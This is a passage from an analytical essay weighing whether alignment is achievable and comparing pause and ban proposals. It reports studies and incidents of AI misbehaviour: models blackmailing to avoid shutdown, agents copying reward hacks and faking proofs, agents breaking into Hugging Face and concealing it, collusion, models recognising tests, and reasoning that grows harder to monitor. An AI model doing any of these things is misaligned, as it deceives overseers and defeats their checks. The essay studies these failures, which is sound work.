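Let p be the probability, before considering past failure, that nobody will find a method in time. Let q be the probability that research so far would have failed even in a world where somebody does find a method in time. If nobody will ever find one in time, research so far was certain to fail. The revised probability is:

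p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose someone starts at 50%. If past research would have failed 80% of the time even in a solvable world, its failure raises the probability to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. If it would have failed only 20% of the time, the figure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The starting point makes a difference too:

| Starting probability that nobody finds a method in time | Revised, if past research would have failed 80% of the time anyway | Revised, if it would have failed 20% of the time anyway |
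|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

Two people who both start at 50% and know the same history of failure can therefore reach very different estimates. Christiano thinks the search has hardly begun, which puts him near 56%. Harms thinks MIRI looked hard, which puts him nearer 83%. To go from 50% to 95% on this evidence alone, someone would have to believe that past research had about a 95% chance of finding a method if the problem was solvable in time.

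One rough way to estimate q is to assume that, if somebody finds a method in time, the discovery is equally likely to come at any point in the research done before the deadline. Then q is the share of that research still to come, so it is 80% if researchers have done a fifth of the work and 20% if they have done four-fifths. If AI researchers will do ten times as much useful work before the deadline as people have done so far, q is about 91%, and past failure raises a starting figure of 50% only to 52%. Someone who thinks people won't be able to trust that work should leave most of it out of the estimate.

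How methods have failed also matters. Soares thinks most of the approaches he surveyed miss the same difficulty. Researchers may have tried only a narrow range of approaches, which would make q high, or every approach may face this difficulty, as a universal objection claims. To find out, researchers would have to try approaches that differ as much as possible from the existing ones. Soares similarly asked for a hundred largely unrelated agendas.

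Harms says that Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing about the experiences behind MIRI's pessimism, and that nobody should come away from one short book as pessimistic as its authors. That is sensible, but it means that MIRI's years of largely private research can justify more confidence inside MIRI than outside it.

Christiano's point about effort is weaker now than it was in 2022. Researchers have had four more years, and in September 2026 Hubinger still said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Those years should raise everyone's estimate of the chance that nobody will find a method in time, but how much again depends on how good the research was.

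Past failure is much weaker evidence for the claim that no method can exist. A method could exist and take two hundred years to find, in which case twenty years of research would almost certainly have failed. If the chance of failing was 97% even with a method to be found, someone who started out 50% confident that no method can exist should end up about 51% confident.

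## What experiments and incidents show about the objections

Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how well alignment training works, and AI agents have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Both supporters and critics of the universal objections find support in the results. But a result favours one side only if that side had more reason than the other to expect it, so even an alarming result does not help settle the dispute if both sides expected it.

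Neither side published forecasts for most of these results, so readers have to infer them from earlier writing. Soares's sharp left turn implies that alignment training may work well on today's systems and then fail when their abilities suddenly jump, so it predicts very little about today's systems. Many believers also hold a broader view that does make predictions about them, which is that training controls a system's behaviour in situations like those it trained on and leaves its behaviour elsewhere more or less to chance. Critics such as Christiano also expect present methods to fail in many ways, but they expect researchers to notice the failures early and find fixes that carry over to new situations.

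### Training on near-copies and training on advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. They used three dilemmas to measure how often a model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

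Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the AI did the right thing reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on near-copies brought no improvement on separate automated audits for other kinds of misbehaviour.

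The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In the test, the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools. The advice conversations reduced misbehaviour just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on them had the best overall score on the audits. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was much higher, at 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

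Believers would have expected the near-copies not to improve the audit results. Critics could also have expected the near-copies to disappoint, so their failure is only weak evidence for either side. But critics thought researchers would find a better version, and after a few attempts Kutasov and colleagues did. The success of their advice training favours the critics, because believers had much less reason to expect that advising other people would change what an AI does when its own shutdown is at stake.

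That success is evidence against only the broader view. It is compatible with a sharp left turn, because the models gained no great new abilities during the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the techniques will work as models become more capable. They also don't expect the techniques to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

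Other results on this kind of training are mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in settings much like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the two kinds of document led to roughly the same scores. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had trained on first.

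Bad behavior can also carry over to new tasks. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that a model trained with its own payoff on display can keep pursuing displayed payoffs in kinds of tasks it has never seen, and do those tasks worse as a result.

Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic about alignment training in general in its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote there that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so its researchers had seen how they worked in practice. The team's judgement shifts the evidence slightly back towards the believers, but "often" isn't a rate, and critics never said that most alignment training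 carries over.

A perfect score on an alignment test can also be weak evidence of alignment. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic had also trained the model on near-copies of the test dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Believers in the objections had warned that good behaviour under observation might prove little. Critics of the objections can reply that Anthropic's interpretability researchers found the problem, which is how Christiano hoped people would learn about deception.

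### Cheating among teammates

Kutasov and colleagues tested models one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied them in groups, running 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to trick the test, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish honestly. In most of the experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions. The figures below are for the model Vaid used most, gpt-5.6-luna.

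| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on another problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

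Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the record gave no verdict.

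Neither side should be surprised that AI agents will game a faulty test. People who accept the objections can fairly say that anyone who had tested these agents only one at a time would have badly misjudged them. This is a small example of their main worry, that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of how an AI will behave in another.

The differences between models give the critics more support. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If ability alone led to cheating, one of the most capable models in the study should not have been the exception. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. One model's good record on one type of programming problem therefore supports only limited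 conclusions.

The agents' reasons also looked more like conformity than the pursuit of an alien goal. They often wrote that a cheat must be all right because the system had accepted an earlier one. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the tests counted as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw neither that sentence nor anyone else's work. This fits the claim by Barnett and colleagues that AI misbehaviour looks human. Such misbehaviour can still be harmful, since people also do terrible things because everyone around them is doing them.

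Google DeepMind researchers saw agents cheat in an experiment where they had not planted the behavior. They told 100 agents to prove mathematical theorems without cheating, but 14% cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In one run, the agents produced 37 genuine proofs before one of them found a flaw in the proof checker. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to pass off fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

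More agents objected than cheated, and the believers' arguments give little reason to expect that. The checker still accepted 34 worthless proofs. Better enforcement tools might have prevented this, so the failure looks easier to fix than it would be in a group where no agent objected to cheating.

### The Hugging Face break-in and a shelved model

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

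People who accept the argument for power-seeking had predicted for years that capable agents would seek access and conceal their actions in pursuit of almost any goal, even a good test score. The break-in should therefore trouble critics such as Amodei, who called that argument vague and conceptual. It is less of a problem for Christiano, who already accepted that AI systems might well take power. Gioino reports that Soares told a podcast the incident gave him hope because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without any known lasting harm, and Christiano could say much the same.

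It is still unclear how much the agents led one another to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents would probably not have found where the others were exchanging messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. It also says there is currently no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group, as the objectors in DeepMind's experiment did.

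Barnett and colleagues expect people to see such failures and correct them, but the record on this is poor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which a model acted without permission on the live internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. It blames its operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had not corrected them in time.

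In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Critics can say that the tests worked and the company acted on the results even though this hurt the company, while believers can say that a leading developer with every reason to prevent it still produced a new model too badly aligned to release. Both descriptions are accurate, so the episode does little to settle the disagreement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To learn more from the episode, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI had removed the deception or only made it harder to detect, and they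 can't determine this from a pass on the same tests.

### Whether alignment is keeping up

In March 2026, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, sketched his intuitions in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but that people were trusting them with higher stakes and alignment was not improving fast enough to match.

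AI systems can become better aligned and more dangerous at the same time. Suppose they misbehave half as often each year, but each failure does three times as much damage because the systems have more power. The expected damage then grows by half every year, even though every test score improves.

Barak thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea, to find ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience. He expects AI to help with this work but not to take it over, and says people cannot wait for AI to solve alignment because companies will meanwhile use AI in riskier ways. He thinks the worst problem is that governments and institutions are unprepared. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but thinks a pause is impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well.

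He was hopeful mainly because alignment had kept improving even after AI work became too much for people to supervise reliably. Models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so companies could use some models to monitor others. He warned that this needed constant checking, because if models started scheming, people would struggle even to measure their alignment.

Events since March have weakened that hope. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reaching the internet, and hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They chose leaders, pressured one another, and investigated the prospect of their own destruction. OpenAI did not disclose the attack until the end of July, and the public learned in August that it had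 been much worse than the first announcements implied.

These agents colluded, so Barak's observation about collusion no longer holds. Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

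A list of the year's worst incidents can't show that alignment is getting worse overall, because it leaves out how often agents behaved well. More capable agents with more access can also cause worse incidents without being more likely to misbehave, which is close to what Barak predicted. He had also named the alignment of large groups of agents as a gap in the research. The incidents show that the stakes are rising, which nobody in this dispute denies, but they are weaker evidence about whether alignment can catch up.

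### From systems that can't overpower people to systems that could

All this evidence comes from systems that could not have overpowered humanity. Believers have a strong reason to doubt that it applies to systems that could, because an AI, like Yudkowsky's borrower, may behave well only while the stakes are small. Experimenters can't safely test this by giving an AI a real chance to take over, though they can vary almost anything else about its situation.

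The safeguards may also all stop working at about the same time. *Returning to ARC*, an essay connected with the Alignment Research Center, says that even optimists about monitoring and similar methods expect them to break down at some point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay calls it plausible that every such method will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Hubinger also takes this worry seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human, but he remains very worried about later models.

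The critics' best answer is that each new generation tests whether lessons from the previous one still hold, if progress comes in the small steps Christiano expects. A long run of successful predictions would then be evidence about the next generation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers a small example. AI agents looked for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

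This also supports Christiano's hope that AIs can speed up alignment research, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. Progress on other faults may be harder to judge. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write up their work so persuasively that a reviewer believes they have achieved something they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A model 4.7 times larger than another is also still a long way from one that could defeat humanity.

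People who accept the objections and cite the Hugging Face break-in must also count good behaviour in weak systems. They can fairly give it less weight, because a dangerous AI has a reason to fake good behaviour and usually no reason to fake bad behaviour. Suppose a dangerous AI that recognises most tests behaves well in 95% of them, and a safe one in 99%. One failure multiplies the odds of danger by five, while one clean result reduces them by only about 4%. A hundred independent clean results would still cut the odds to about a sixtieth of their original value. But if an AI that recognises one test also recognises the others, the results aren't independent, and a hundred similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

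Researchers could learn more by comparing how often a model misbehaves when it believes someone is watching and when it believes it could get away with it. They would have to examine its internal workings to make sure it really held those beliefs. People who accept the objections should expect the gap between the two rates to widen as models become more capable, even while ordinary test scores improve. They should become more hopeful if the gap stays close to zero through several generations of models, including one with a sudden large jump in ability. If the gap keeps widening, and retraining closes it only on the tests used for retraining, critics of the objections should give up much of their confidence that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

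If an AI were given a fake opportunity to take over the world and didn't take it, people who hold these objections would still have some reason for doubt, because an AI clever enough to take over would be very hard to fool with a fake opportunity.

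## When expected failure justifies a pause, and when a permanent ban

Governments deciding whether to halt AI development need to compare the chance that building superintelligence now would turn out well with the chance that building it later would, and allow for what could go wrong in between. They can do this without first settling whether alignment will succeed.

### A simple model of waiting

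Let a be the chance that building superintelligence now ends well, and b the chance that building it after T more years of work ends well. Let h be the chance, each year, that waiting ends in disaster by another route, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The chance of getting through all T years is (1 − h)^T, so waiting is better if:

- (1 − h)^T × b > a

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, b or h.

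| Who is deciding | a | b | T | h | Score for waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pessimist who expects research to help | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Wait |
| An optimist who expects research to help | 0.9 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.93 | Wait |
| An optimist who expects little from research | 0.9 | 0.93 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.88 | Build now |
| A pessimist who expects little from research | 0.3 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.29 | Build now |

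The optimist in the second row thinks present methods have a 90% chance of working and knows of no decisive objection to them, but should still wait because five years of work would remove most of the remaining danger. A pause can therefore be justified without an objection that applies to every alignment method.

The last two rows show that the case for a pause depends more on how much the odds would improve during it than on how bad they are now. Someone who has no hope that alignment research will succeed has little reason to pause for it, though they may have a reason to want a ban.

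The model also implies that another year of waiting is worth it as long as it raises b by a larger proportion than h takes away. If b is 0.6 and h is 1%, the extra year must raise b to at least 0.607. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied a similar trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined. A successful superintelligence could reduce most of those other risks, so waiting leaves people exposed to them for longer.

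### What surviving without superintelligence is worth

So far the model has covered only futures in which somebody eventually builds superintelligence. To include a permanent ban, let v be the value of a future in which nobody ever builds it, after allowing for other disasters. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a good outcome with superintelligence. A permanent ban is better than building now if v is greater than a, and better than waiting and then building if v is greater than (1 − h)^T × b. For the pessimist in the first row, those thresholds are 0.3 and 0.49.

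The second comparison assumes that people will build after 20 years regardless of what they have learned. Suppose instead that v is 0.5 and that research has an even chance of raising the odds of success to 0.9 or leaving them at 0.3, which gives the same average of 0.6. If people can tell which has happened, they will build in the first case and refrain in the second. Waiting then scores 0.82 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.57, compared with 0.5 for a permanent ban and 0.49 for a pause after which people build regardless.

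This advantage disappears if people can't tell good odds from bad ones when the 20 years end. The condition for ending a halt therefore matters as much as its length.

### If no method can exist

If the impossibility claim is true, research can never raise b, so b stays equal to a. Waiting then scores (1 − h)^T × a, which is lower than a if there is any chance of another disaster. A pause for alignment research therefore gains nothing, and the remaining choices are a permanent ban or gambling on building superintelligence. A superintelligence could turn out harmless by luck. If the chance of that were 5%, a ban would be right for anyone who valued a future without superintelligence at more than 0.05.

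The mathematical and evolutionary arguments that alignment is impossible are too weak to justify certainty, but someone might reasonably think there is some chance that it is. That person should usually still prefer a conditional ban to a permanent one. If an alignment method exists, researchers may find it and end the halt. If none exists, a ban that can be lifted only once a method is found will last as long as a permanent one.

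A permanent ban is better than a conditional pause only if people are likely to think they have met the condition when they haven't. If the chance of that mistake is 5% each decade, the chance of making it at least once in a century is about 40%. The argument for a permanent ban therefore rests partly on distrust of future governments and scientists. But a permanent ban would be a law or a treaty, which those future governments could repeal.

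### Deaths during a delay

The fullest case against long delays is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience. He now argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them.

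Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a good superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

In the terms used above, Bostrom's assumptions make v equal to 40/1,400, or about 0.03, so a permanent ban makes sense only if building has less than a 3% chance of ending well. This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, v would be 40/60, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%.

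Even on these assumptions, launching immediately may be worse than waiting. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people face a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40 before launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion g each year. If p is the risk today, and r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to wait is:

- t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

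If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of its results:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 99% | Wait 36 years | Wait 16 years | Wait 5 years |

A short delay is enough if safety work reduces the risk quickly, and waiting is often not worthwhile when progress is slow. In Bostrom's model, a delay of decades is best only if the risk is very high and falls slowly. Launching immediately is best in the model even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, if safety work reduces that risk by only 1% a year. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the assumptions. Bostrom also adds versions in which people care less about the distant future, or are reluctant to bet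 the life they have on a much longer one. Both changes generally lengthen the wait, though discounting the future can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

Bostrom's model also overstates deaths during a short pause about threefold. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are far from death. For the optimist in the second row of the first table, lowering h from 2.5% to 0.8% raises the score for waiting five years from 0.86 to 0.94, which is enough to beat building now. The correction matters less for long delays, because people now alive would grow old during them.

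Bostrom observes that the best launch date for superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while healthy young people can wait longer. He also says that a medical breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. If age-related decline slowed by 90% without superintelligence, 50 years of waiting would do less harm than 10 years does now. People who want a long halt therefore have an unusually strong reason to support research on ageing.

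In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's survival, but set it aside and may never write it. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can in theory be best if future generations count. On that view, a year's ordinary deaths are a terrible loss but do not end humanity's future, so h should include only disasters that would. Much of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and MIRI's demand for a halt comes from the moral choice of whether to count future generations, and would remain even if everyone agreed about alignment.

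### Pausing early or late

Bostrom advises moving quickly until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then pausing before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to speed up greatly at that point, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. Progress might be very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year, before returns diminish. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts a few months to a few years.

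In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues call for governments to stop much earlier, before anyone has trained a dangerous system. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should set limits well below the likely danger point. Once a dangerous system exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes far more intrusive measures.

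The disagreement is about whether people can safely study a system that could overpower them. The rapid progress Bostrom describes depends on confining such a system while researchers test and alter it. Someone who accepts the argument about the first critical try will reply that running the system in a laboratory is already that try. Researchers could study a slightly weaker system instead, but then they would have to know that the lessons apply to the stronger one.

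A late pause also requires a way to stop everyone at once. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra precautions, because the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he says any company's lead is now only a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. A late pause of several years would therefore need an international agreement that governments had prepared well in advance. People who favour a late pause have reason to support much of MIRI's work on an "off switch" now, even if they would use the switch later than MIRI would.

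### Secret projects, weak enforcement and concentrated power

A halt can fail if somebody breaks it. Suppose the pessimist's 20-year halt also carries a 3% chance each year that a secret project builds superintelligence. If the secret developers had the same 30% chance of success that open developers have now, the halt would score 0.39, still better than building now. If secrecy and haste cut their chance to 10%, the halt would score 0.31, barely better than building now. So a halt that might be broken can still be worth having, unless the secret developers are much more careless than the open ones.

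Bostrom warns that a halt could move development underground or to the least cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security could move it into the military. He also worries that if a halt comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, companies could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends.

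The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training to prevent that leap. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could enforce the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Under the draft, countries could keep their existing chips under supervision so that people can go on using present AI systems. But a country that openly abandoned the agreement could then start training quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond.

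All this monitoring gives governments more power. Bostrom fears that the powers needed to enforce a worldwide halt could make a totalitarian future more likely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but say the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This reply works best against people who are optimistic about alignment. If alignment fails, nobody will control the superintelligence, and the companies' race will lead to extinction instead of tyranny. MIRI can still say that extinction is worse than the powers its inspectors would need, but then the argument depends on how likely extinction is.

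### One project under international control

Some people who fear the AI race would end it by replacing all the competitors with a single project. MIRI (2025) considered a version with one frontier project under tight international control and a ban on all other development. It concluded that by far the most likely outcome would still be that everyone dies.

A single project would remove the pressure to beat competitors, but it would not provide an alignment method. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators and international bodies don't know how to align advanced AI either. In the model, a single project helps only to the extent that it uses the lack of competition to wait and raise b. If it starts training a superintelligence immediately, its chance of success is a, plus whatever some extra care adds.

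Someone who thinks alignment mainly takes diligence could highly value that extra care. MIRI thinks the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet, so even careful people would fail. Its draft agreement does include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, but alongside a mature science of alignment.

Centralisation also carries a political risk. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The merged project would still have rivals outside the West, so the worry would be stronger for a worldwide monopoly.

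### Comparing proposals by how they would end

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised two of the best-known appeals for a halt, an open letter in March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, and in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

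| Proposal | What it would halt | Exit condition | Kind of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Conditional ban |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Left open, but may include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work | Conditional ban |
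| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium | Conditional ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | None | Permanent ban |
| The same bill | Advanced AI development | A new federal regulator is working and has set safety rules | Conditional ban |

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause without requiring any result. AI labs were supposed to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but the companies did not pause. In a talk that year, Yudkowsky said humanity was too far behind to catch up in six months (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He wanted an international coalition to ban large training runs. In the model, six months is too short to raise b much if alignment needs a new science. But it could be long enough to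 write rules or set up inspections, which would make a longer halt easier to enforce.

The Statement on Superintelligence has the simplest conditions that refer to safety, requiring both scientific agreement and public support before the halt ends. More than 71,000 people have signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the institute's polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Requiring public support makes sense even if alignment turns out to be easy, because everyone would bear the remaining risk. But the statement doesn't specify how broad a consensus must be or whose opinion counts, which matters because employees of AI companies know the most about the technology and also have the most to gain from ending the halt.

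MIRI's draft is much more detailed about what governments would stop. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations. Better algorithms would make these limits less effective over time, which is another reason the draft restricts research.

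The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each country's inspectors would need to confirm that the other was not cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they also propose reaching the agreement in stages.

They think the halt might last decades. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can still end a long-term agreement early. They also reject the idea that AI systems will make a long halt unnecessary by doing alignment research. They argue that early systems may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create.

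The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence with no provision for ending the ban, but its halt on other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The department could do this without anyone showing that alignment works. The data centre bill is similar. According to the *Washington Examiner*, its text calls for legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", and Congress would decide whether it had passed such a law.

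Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that people could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The permanent ban could therefore apply to an AI that was only as good as people at many kinds of work. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, people could go to prison for up to 20 years for continuing work that is now routine.

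The public arguments for the bill don't support a permanent ban. Sanders said it was irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced while their leaders admitted to losing control. Better methods would answer that objection, because it concerns present ones. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the bill. One, at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and the other, at Google DeepMind, favoured a ban "for the foreseeable future". Both statements fit a conditional ban better than a permanent one.

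Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill for a similar reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the world might need to pause temporarily, possibly for years, until people understood regulation and alignment much better. But he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their domestic ban would apply even without such agreements. President Trump opposes international control of AI and told the United Nations that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reports.

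The strongest practical argument against including an exit condition in a ban is that companies would spend the halt trying to satisfy the condition only on paper. But the drafters can make the test as demanding as they like. Someone who doubts that alignment is impossible gives up a great deal by refusing to name any test.

### Waiting for smarter people

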